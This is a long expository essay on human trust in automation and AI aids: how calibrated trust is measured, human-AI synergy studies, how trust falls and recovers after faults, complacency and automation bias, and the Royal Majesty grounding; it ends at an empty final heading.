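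It is risky to reverse the distrust scores and add them to the trust scores, as researchers do when they want a single number, because two operators with the same total could have very different attitudes. One may be mildly positive about everything and the other both confident and wary.

### The missing common unit

A more basic objection would remain even with better questionnaires. Lee and See's diagonal requires trust and capability to share a scale, but they have no common unit. If an operator rates their trust at 5 out of 7 and the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, nobody can say whether the operator trusts it too much. Researchers can see whether ratings rise when the aid improves, but not whether they rise by the right amount.

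Researchers could ask operators how often they think the aid is right. The answers would be in the same unit as reliability, but they would measure only belief, and trust also involves feeling. Researchers would still have to choose a measure of capability, and Conflict Probe shows how much that choice can matter.

Behavioural measures, such as how often an operator accepts advice or checks the raw data, avoid some of these difficulties, but on their own they show only how much people rely on a system. In the day-and-night example, an operator who relies on the aid in half of all cases could be right 82.5 per cent of the time or 67.5 per cent, depending on which half. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed studies that tried to improve calibration and found that the way those studies measured it often limited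 what one could conclude.

Measuring appropriate reliance case by case is more informative. Participants first answer a question alone, then see the aid's answer, and then give a final answer. When they started out wrong and the aid was right, the researcher counts how often they switched. When they started out right and the aid was wrong, the researcher counts how often they kept their own answer. Someone who always follows the aid will score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. Both measures are shares of cases, so the researcher doesn't have to compare a rating with a percentage.

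This method has its own weakness because it judges decisions with hindsight. An operator who follows the camera aid by day will be wrong in one case out of ten, and the researcher will record some of those cases as overreliance, even though following the aid by day was the right policy. Lee and See similarly say that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to errors. It is fairer to judge an operator's reliance over many cases of the same kind, using only what the operator could have known at the time. Asking for an answer in advance may also change behaviour, because people may defend an opinion once they have committed to it.

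Chiou and Lee propose a more radical change, arguing that research on calibration has neglected the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, including how people can influence the automation. In their view, the goal is to support a process of trusting in which the person and the automation respond to each other, rather than to maximise or calibrate trust. Success then depends on how well the two cooperate and resolve conflicts between their goals.

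Sheridan describes automation that could build a model of its user from their past interactions and predict what they are likely to do. It might then suggest an easier display, or disable certain controls if the user seemed to be heading for trouble. This is a proposal for research, without data, and it could backfire, since a machine that behaves differently with each user may be harder to predict.

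The relational view suits systems that can adapt, and it draws attention to things that a trust rating doesn't measure. With the camera aid, for example, it would favour software that signals when the picture is getting too dark and lets the operator correct its mistakes. But to find out whether this helped, a researcher would still want to know whether the operator relied on the aid when it was right. Chiou and Lee's approach therefore seems more useful as an addition to measuring appropriate reliance than as a replacement.

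### Designing for appropriate trust

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". More trust helps only people who trust a system too little, and it harms those who already trust it too much. Designers can easily raise trust without improving anything else. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a computer interface more, and a formal photograph of the author increased trust in a research article.

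They recommend showing operators how the automation has performed and how its performance depends on the situation. A "75 per cent accurate" label on the camera aid would be true but useless. With separate figures for day and night, the operator would know when to rely on it.

They also recommend making automation simpler, even though this can make it less capable. Suppose a more sophisticated camera aid is right 80 per cent of the time, but its errors follow no pattern that the operator can detect. The operator can do no better than 80 per cent, by always relying on it. The original aid is right 75 per cent of the time, but an operator who knows that it performs poorly at night can reach 82.5 per cent. Lee and See call this a trade-off between *trustworthy* automation, which performs well, and *trustable* automation, whose capability people can judge. They do not say how often the simpler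 system would give better results in practice, and in this example it would give worse results if the sophisticated aid were right 85 per cent of the time.

### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

Lee and See expected that appropriate trust could help people and automation perform better together than either would alone. Many studies of AI now test this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person does better with AI than alone, from *synergy*, where the two together do better than either alone. The camera operator who relies on the aid only by day achieves synergy.

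In experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people alone (augmentation), but they don't outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone (synergy). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included a test of the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two. The same researchers found a similar pattern in a 2024 review of 106 experiments, most of which involved older kinds of AI.

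*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 review, in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. People did much better with the AI than alone, but would have done better still by accepting all its answers. The explanation given there is that people who were less accurate than the AI were also not very good at deciding when to trust it.

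The experiments behind these averages differed widely in their results. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 review found losses in decision-making tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating content. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were the better of the two, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at spotting the AI's mistakes. In the 2026 analysis, synergy was greater when people and AI divided the work, much as the camera operator does by leaving the daytime cases to the aid. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, since those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

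When people and an AI perform worse together than they could, the people may have trusted the AI too much or too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the problem was disuse. Participants had to decide whether a signal was present, with help from a fairly accurate aid that gave a yes-or-no answer and an estimate of its certainty. That information should help people rely on an aid in the right cases, but participants used it about as badly as the least efficient models predicted, and much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgements.

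The best evidence for synergy comes from experiments in which people could talk with the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, was right 71 per cent of the time. People working with GPT-4o did better than people or GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with it turned a wrong answer into a right one in 29 per cent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6 per cent. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, also improved people's performance, although it was right only 39 per cent of the time alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers.

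Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older set of experiments, in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. These people gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right, but achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the improvement possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. In some tasks, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their judgement. Someone who deferred readily could therefore look skilled with an accurate AI and careless with a poor one.

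Conversation might explain the contrast, because people who can ask questions can test a doubtful answer before accepting it. But the two sets of experiments also used different questions, people and AI systems. A fairer test would give everyone the same questions and the same model, and let only some of them reply to it. GPT-4o was also only about 15 percentage points more accurate than the average participant. With a much stronger model, people would have fewer mistakes to catch and would be more likely to be wrong when they overruled it.

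## How trust forms, falls and recovers

Two operators can rate their trust in a machine equally while one is gaining confidence in it and the other is losing it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, point out that most experiments would miss this difference because they measure trust only once, at the end. Lee and See describe a loop in which people use a machine more when they trust it, and the experience of using it changes their trust. This helps explain why a fault can permanently put one person off a machine and barely affect another.

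### What operators bring

Operators trust a machine to some degree before they first switch it on. In a review also called *Trust in Automation*, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) used 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 to divide trust into three layers.

*Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind, which may vary with culture, age and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, including the risk, the difficulty of the task and the person's own state, such as their mood. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the system. Some of it forms before use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar systems, and the rest changes during use.

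Suppose a driver who is wary of gadgets hires a car with a lane-keeping system. Good reviews have raised their trust in the system a little, but heavy rain at the start of the drive lowers it. After an hour in which the car has not drifted once, they trust the system more than they expected to.

Yang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much disposition matters. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested them on 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one new one. Participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

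After the 40 pairs, trust was about 13 points higher for each extra ten percentage points of reliability, and 4.5 points higher for each extra ten points on a questionnaire about general readiness to trust machines. This general readiness therefore still mattered after all 40 pairs, although they took only about ten minutes. It had no significant effect on how much trust changed after each pair, which suggests that it mainly affects how much people trust the system at the start.

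A meta-analysis of research on trust in automation found that, in correlational studies, trust was more strongly related to characteristics of the automation than to those of the person. The average correlations were 0.41 and 0.16, and the latter accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in trust. In experiments that compared groups, the two kinds of factor had similar effects, of 0.53 and 0.49 standard deviations. There were too few studies of the environment to estimate its effect.

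Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway while they could watch videos. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told drivers that half of their payment depended on their performance. Average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 on the first drive to 3.8 on the second. Drivers also took over more often, 3.3 times compared with 1.3, and spent less of their time looking at the videos, 27 per cent compared with 42.

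These are sensible reactions to greater risk, but a car that drifts is also performing worse. The experiment therefore cannot separate situational trust from what the drivers learned about the car.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray ran the classic experiments on how trust changes during use. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. In the first experiment, published in 1992, operators completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

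Trust rose gently while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault. But John Lee reports in the dissertation behind these papers, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that both temporary and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Recovery was gradual too, and Lee and See note that trust did not fully return to its earlier level when reliability improved. When a fault persisted, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

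Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust on the trial before, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form,

trust now = *a* × previous trust + *b* × output − *c* × fault,

where *fault* is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old trust carries over. If it is close to 1, trust changes slowly and a single fault affects it for a long time. If it is close to 0, the operator judges the machine almost entirely by its latest performance. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 literature review on air traffic management, only the latest one or two experiences in a session had any effect in Lee's model, apart from the trust that operators brought to it.

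In the dissertation's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. In a third experiment, the model also worked with different faults, and the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

These figures look very different from the low correlations between trust and use in Patton and Wickens's review. But those correlations were calculated across different people, while Lee and Moray followed the same people over time.

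Trust explains only part of that variance. The model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts later values of a series from earlier ones, and people who used a controller on the last trial will often use it on the next out of habit. The fixed biases also account for lasting differences between people. A fairer test of trust's contribution would be to remove trust from the model and measure how much worse it predicts use.

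### Trust and self-confidence

According to Lee and Moray, operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to switch to manual control when the reverse is true.

The same fault can therefore affect two people differently. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who knew the streets could use their own knowledge instead, while the others had to put up with the aid's mistakes.

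People can also misjudge their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which the automation's performance was based on the participant's own behaviour and was exactly as good, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. To correct their choices, such people would need to see their own record as well as the machine's.

Studies disagree about whether trust and self-confidence are independent. Lee and Moray's analysis suggested that they were, and the air traffic review reports that they have different causes, with system faults reducing trust and operators' own accidents reducing self-confidence. Yang and colleagues disagree, because their participants' trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid was right and the participant had been wrong, but by 1.2 points when both had been right.

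The findings are compatible if trust and self-confidence usually have different causes but some events affect both. For example, an aid that catches an operator's mistake could raise trust and lower self-confidence, which would make the operator much more likely to use it.

The rule is also hard to test because it compares a person's rating of the machine with their rating of themselves, and it is unclear whether a 7 means the same on both scales. The fixed bias in Lee and Moray's model may help, since it can account for a person's habit of scoring themselves slightly higher or lower than machines.

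Even if the comparison is accurate, operators learn only which option is better, and both may be bad. Lee and See report that drivers with little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves faced a double bind that increased their workload.

### How one fault can end use

An invented example shows how the loop between trust and use can make a temporary fault matter permanently. It is much simpler than Lee and Moray's fitted model. Suppose that trust and capability share a scale from 0 to 100, and that in each period of use, trust moves 30 per cent of the way towards the capability the operator observes:

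new trust = old trust + 0.3 × (observed capability − old trust).

An operator's trust starts at 80, which matches the machine's capability. A fault reduces capability to 40 for one period, and trust falls to 80 + 0.3 × (40 − 80) = 68. Capability then returns to 80. The operator's self-confidence determines what happens next.

| Period | Machine's capability | Trust if self-confidence is 60 | Trust if self-confidence is 70 |
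|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fault | 40 | 68 | 68 |
| First period after | 80 | 71.6 | 68 (manual control) |
| Second period after | 80 | 74.1 | 68 (manual control) |
| Fifth period after | 80 | 78.0 | 68 (manual control) |

The operator with a self-confidence of 60 keeps using the machine, sees that it works again, and regains about half of the lost trust in two periods. The operator with a self-confidence of 70 switches to manual control when trust reaches 68. They no longer see how the machine performs, so their trust stays at 68 however well it would have worked. If their self-confidence is accurate, they perform at 70 from then on, although the machine would have performed at 80.

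Both operators learn from evidence in the same way, and neither is unreasonable at any step. Lee and See similarly argue that a small difference in people's initial disposition to trust could lead one person to use a machine and another to work by hand, after which their trust would diverge further. They suggest this may explain why people differ so much in their trust of the same automation, and why some use only automatic control and others only manual.

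The loop can also keep trust too high. Operators monitor highly trusted automation less, as Muir and Moray found, so they may miss occasional faults and their trust can keep growing.

If the operator in the right-hand column uses the machine for just one more period after the repair, their trust rises to 71.6, above their self-confidence, and they will keep using it. Lee and See mention that people sometimes explore in this way, knowingly accepting worse performance to find out how a system behaves. But such an experiment becomes less attractive as the consequences of an error become more serious. The air traffic review cites work by Riley in which people took longer to turn automation back on after a failure when the risk was high.

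While the operator works by hand, the system could display what the automation would have done. The operator could then see whether the automation had recovered before taking the risk of relying on it.

### Which faults cost the most trust

Yang and colleagues measured how much trust changed after each pair of pictures. The table gives the average changes on their scale of 0 to 100.

| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
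|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure reduced trust about three times as much as a success increased it. Yang and colleagues see this as confirmation that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. A common explanation for such results, given in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), is that people expect automation to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight.

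People could lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success without being biased against failures. Suppose someone rates their trust in an aid at 75 out of 100, and moves that rating 6 per cent of the way towards 100 when the aid is right and 6 per cent of the way towards 0 when it is wrong. A success adds 1.5 points and a failure removes 4.5, which is close to what Yang and colleagues observed. The failure has more effect only because it is further from what the person expected. To show a real bias against failures, researchers would have to find a larger difference than this rule produces.

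The last three rows suggest that people partly forgive an error that does no harm. When participants had been right and the aid was wrong, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they followed it, but 3.7 if they kept their own answer. Yang and colleagues find this worrying, since the recommendation was equally bad in both cases. However, participants chose whether to follow the aid, and those who did probably trusted it more at that moment, so they had more trust to lose.

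#### Errors on easy tasks

People also seem to lose more trust when a machine fails at something they could have done themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that failures on tasks operators found easy undermined trust in automated aids. Yang and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect. A wrong recommendation that led to a wrong final answer reduced trust by 5.0 points if the participant's initial answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong, a difference that did not quite reach significance.

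Operators lose more trust when a machine fails at a task they find easy, for at least two reasons. An error is easier to notice when the operator knows the answer. It also seems to reveal more about how the machine works, because a human colleague who cannot do the easy part of a job is unlikely to manage the hard part. This inference is less reliable for machines. A camera aid might miss a person in plain view because of glare and still detect a distant figure no human would notice.

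#### Unpredictable faults

In Muir and Moray's study, operators lost more trust over variable errors than over constant ones, which they could compensate for. In the model above, an operator who learns to correct a pump's constant error observes a higher capability than the pump has alone.

The size of a fault also affects trust, but the effect varies between settings. According to the air traffic review, Muir found that trust fell as faults grew larger, whereas Moffa and Stokes (1997) found that only large discrepancies made medical staff doubt a decision support system. Moffa and Stokes thought the staff deferred to the system as an expert. If so, small errors could go uncorrected and gradually make diagnoses worse.

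#### Early faults

Lee and See report that early unreliability lowers trust and reliance even after the system improves. The invented model can produce this effect even though it gives early faults no special weight. Suppose an operator has a self-confidence of 65 and starts with a trust of 72 in a machine whose capability is 80. If a fault occurs immediately, trust drops 9.6 points to 62.4 and the operator switches to manual control permanently. If the fault occurs after five good periods, when trust has risen to 78.7, trust drops 11.6 points to 67.1 but then recovers.

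Ebinger and colleagues directly tested whether the timing of failures affects how much trust falls. On a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the beginning for half of the drivers and near the end for the others. Trust fell by 31 per cent after the early failures and 35 per cent after the late ones, which was not a significant difference. With only 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that early failures reduced trust more.

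Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think this was because they measured trust differently. One study used a questionnaire at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds, and found that late failures did more harm. Another added up changes in trust over the whole session and found that early failures did more harm. A late failure left too little time in the session to record the whole period of low trust that followed.

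A long period of poor performance at the start seems to matter more for trust. In Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues' *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), people identified the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. Trust rose when the aid's reliability improved from 70 to 100 per cent, but declined when it improved from 50 to 100 per cent. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable.

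The loop between trust and use cannot fully explain this result, because the aid kept giving recommendations whether or not people followed them. Perhaps people could not tell that the aid had improved, since they received no feedback on their performance. But *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment that gave immediate feedback, and trust still did not follow changes in the aid's reliability. People who have decided that an aid is useless may stop paying attention to it.

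### When trust recovers fully

Unlike Lee and Moray's study, several others have found that trust recovers completely. Two experiments in a driving simulator at Ulm University, published in 2019, show this most clearly. In the first, 31 people supervised an automated car on a motorway while playing Tetris. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for about half of them, signalling, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. This group's average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 out of 7, but returned to 5.7 within two measurements and reached 6.0 by the end of the main drive. Those who had no malfunction finished at 5.7.

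The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study also recovered their trust, even though their car had swerved into another lane. Their monitoring of the road rose and fell faster than their trust did. Jieun Lee concludes from the Tsukuba experiments that error-free operation can restore trust after a fault. The air traffic review reports the same finding from Lewandowsky and colleagues' comparison of human and automatic partners.

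The simplest explanation for the difference from Lee and Moray's results is that the drivers kept seeing the automation work. The Ulm experiment returned them to automated driving soon after the malfunction, much like the operator in the middle column of the invented example. Lee and Moray's operators could stay in manual control, which Lee and See suggest may be one reason the operators' trust did not fully recover.

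The seriousness of the fault probably matters too. The car in Ulm failed safely, and none of these drivers could be hurt. Real operators sometimes expect to be much less forgiving. The air traffic review quotes an interview study in which controllers typically said that a tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed". Yet the same review notes that controllers had come to rely on a conflict alert with known reliability problems, because they understood its limitations and could see its benefits. People may therefore be poor at predicting how they will respond to failures in a tool they have used for years.

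Recovery can also look incomplete because a study ended too soon. In the invented example, trust takes nearly seven periods to regain 90 per cent of what it lost, so a researcher who stopped after two would see only half of the loss recovered.

### Apologies and explanations

Designers can try to restore trust with words instead of waiting for better performance, though words may work best before anything goes wrong. In the second Ulm experiment, some of the 47 participants learned in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. When a malfunction occurred during the main drive, their trust hardly changed (from 5.75 to 5.67), while trust among unprepared participants fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning did not significantly reduce trust beforehand.

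Each of these groups had only 11 or 12 people, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. But the result fits the idea that an expected fault reduces trust less because it does not contradict what the operator believes about the system.

Explanations after an error can also help. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice from an AI system. A single error reduced trust substantially, and an explanation afterwards helped restore it, in some cases beyond its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

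If an explanation leaves people trusting a system more than they did before it made an error, the added trust may not be justified. It could be if the explanation taught them when the system was likely to fail, since they could then use it more safely. But if the explanation merely sounded competent, they would have more confidence in a system that had just proved less reliable than they thought. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to test whether people reject the system's next mistake.

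How much trust an apology restores can depend on whom or what the machine blames. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which robots either took the blame ("Sorry, I was too timid to ask questions") or blamed something else ("Sorry, the question was phrased too ambiguously"). Taking the blame restored more trust after failures of competence.

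Taking the blame can make very little difference to trust repair. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), an experiment with about 500 people, trust repair averaged 3.99 when the AI doctor took the blame and 3.77 when it did not, and this choice explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Human-like presentation had a slightly larger effect (4.03 compared with 3.72), and emotional support repaired trust better than information did (3.98 compared with 3.77).

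None of these features makes the next diagnosis more accurate. An explanation of when the system fails can help a patient decide whether to seek a second opinion, but a sympathetic apology may only make them less likely to seek one.

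## Misuse and the failure to monitor

An operator loses trust in a faulty machine only after noticing the fault, so misuse, or overreliance, can go on for a long time. People often miss failures in automation that usually works, and researchers disagree about whether this is carelessness, a limit of human attention or a sensible use of time.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* means checking an automated system too little. The term comes from aviation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes an early definition from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from US pilots. That definition describes a self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Later definitions leave out the self-satisfaction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues,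 2019) reports that most now require that an operator monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. An operator who feels anxious but is too busy to look can be complacent in this sense.

*Automation bias*, a term from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, means letting an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. A pilot with automation bias reads a message that an engine is on fire and shuts it down without checking its temperature. This differs from complacency, in which a pilot stops looking at the engine gauges because the automation has always managed the engines well.

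An *error of omission* occurs when the operator fails to act because the automation gave no prompt. An *error of commission* occurs when the operator does something wrong because the automation recommended it. Complacency usually leads to omissions, but an operator who has stopped checking an aid's advice will also follow it when it is wrong.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Secondary accounts differ on the details, so the times and distances here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

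The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. Its autopilot steered along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were slowly pushing the ship west-south-west.

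The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and nobody had connected it to an external alarm.

The autopilot did not detect the problem either. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but a different company had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot's alarm for bad position data sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But the receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same heading and speed, so the two wrong positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound.

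On the second evening, the officers had several chances to notice the error.

| Time on 10 June | What happened | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.45 p.m. | A target appeared on the radar about where and when the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took it for that buoy, though glare on the sea made it impossible to confirm by eye |
| About 8.30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
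| 9.45 and 10 p.m. | The master (the ship's captain) asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy | The second officer said yes, but had not seen it |
| Soon after 10.10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water directly ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and kept going |
| 10.20 p.m. | The ship suddenly veered | The second officer switched to manual steering |
| 10.25 p.m. | The ship ran aground | The master had just seen Nantucket on the radar and ordered a turn, too late |

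The first buoy was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes. The red lights were on Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, roughly the length of the whole voyage. Its own times give about 33 and a half hours, counting from the first loss of the signal. Lee and See's figure of 24 hours is too low.

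The crew trusted the GPS receiver, which had worked well for more than three years, and the electronic map that showed its positions. They also trusted the alarm to warn them if those positions were bad. Earlier GPS problems had usually set it off, so they had come to treat the alarm, a backup, as their main check. The NTSB cites a 1980 paper in which Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry warned of this "primary/backup inversion".

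The officers neglected several other checks. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart would agree with the map even if the GPS position was wrong. They read the coordinates off a small screen without taking in the letters beside them, although they knew what the letters meant. Someone had left the depth alarm at 0 metres, the setting used in port. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

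The most useful check would have been the Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land and was correct at the site of the grounding. The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified to comparing the two systems' positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and finding them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the ship drifted at a steady rate, the gap at 5 p.m. would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

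The second officer's explanation for claiming to have seen the buoy is an example of automation bias. He told investigators that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. He was supposed to use the buoy to check whether the GPS was right, but he assumed the buoy was there because the GPS showed the ship on track.

Besides overreliance, the NTSB blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The officers had learned to use the system on the job, mostly in routine conditions, so they had little practice in recognising its failures. The master asked the right question about the buoy, but another person gave him a false answer.

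### The 1993 monitoring experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliable automation makes people worse at monitoring. In a simple flight simulation, participants kept a marker on a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants then had to notice and correct themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

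When participants had other tasks to do, they detected about 82 per cent of the automation's failures if its reliability varied, but only about 33 per cent if it was constant. When they only had to monitor the automation, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but participants missed them when they had other work and no particular reason to look.

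When Parasuraman and other colleagues repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, the pilots also missed more failures under constant reliability. Gawron describes related experiments by Victor Riley in which people could let automation sort characters into letters and numbers. Students were no less likely to use the automation after it failed, and a third of the pilots in a follow-up kept using it throughout the period of failure.

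### Do complacent people miss more?

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure complacency as a personal trait, with statements about confidence in devices such as cash machines and automatic landing systems. Lee and See report that when reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected more failures than those with low scores (53.4 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent), although complacent people should be more likely to miss them.

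Lee and See compare this with research on trust between people, which found that people who readily trust others are no more gullible than those who don't, and may be better at judging who is trustworthy. Perhaps people who are comfortable with automation can also adjust their trust more accurately.

The evidence for this is thin. The original experiment, reported in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993), had only 24 participants. If they were divided evenly by reliability condition and then by score, each of those percentages would come from about six people. Among the high scorers, those with the highest scores tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of −0.42), which suggests the opposite. When Prinzel and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 40 students in 2001, high scorers did worse at monitoring, according to Gawron.

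The questionnaire may measure the wrong thing. Someone could agree with one of its statements, "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller", and still check an autopilot carefully. Merritt and colleagues wrote new statements about monitoring and about using automation to reduce workload, and tested them on 475 people online. Only the statements about monitoring predicted how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations. People's stated intentions are weak evidence of how they act when busy, so the new questionnaire still needs to be tested against actual monitoring.

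### Wrong advice and missing prompts

The 1993 experiment measured how well people noticed failures, but not whether they would follow bad advice. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft using gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid that the researchers described as highly but not perfectly reliable.

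When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

The comparison with unaided students shows that the aid caused most of the omissions. There is no such comparison for commissions, since students without an aid had no bad advice to follow. But everyone could see the correct information and knew it was more reliable than the aid, so a lack of evidence cannot explain their mistakes.

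Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar errors among airline pilots in a 1998 simulator study. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures they had to detect unprompted. All those who received a false message about an engine fire eventually shut down the engine, although its other indicators were normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire, none of which had appeared. If the aid's message can change what people remember seeing, their later reports of whether they checked it are unreliable.

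### An explanation based on attention

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. An operator who must divide attention among several tasks gives more of it to the manual ones, because they suffer immediately if neglected, while the automated task usually continues to run well. Each period without a failure makes this allocation seem safer.

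Studies of eye movements support this account. Merritt and colleagues report that operators who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. Incident reports also support it. Gawron describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem with pilots' awareness of their situation, most often because another task distracted them.

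But attention involves more than where people look. Two teams tried to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, and neither succeeded. On the Royal Majesty, the officers looked at the GPS screen every hour to copy down the coordinates, but they did not notice the letters indicating that the coordinates were wrong.

This also helps explain commission errors. An operator may look at a gauge that contradicts the aid but give it too little thought to notice the contradiction. Telling people to look more often would not prevent such an error.

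### When checking less is sensible

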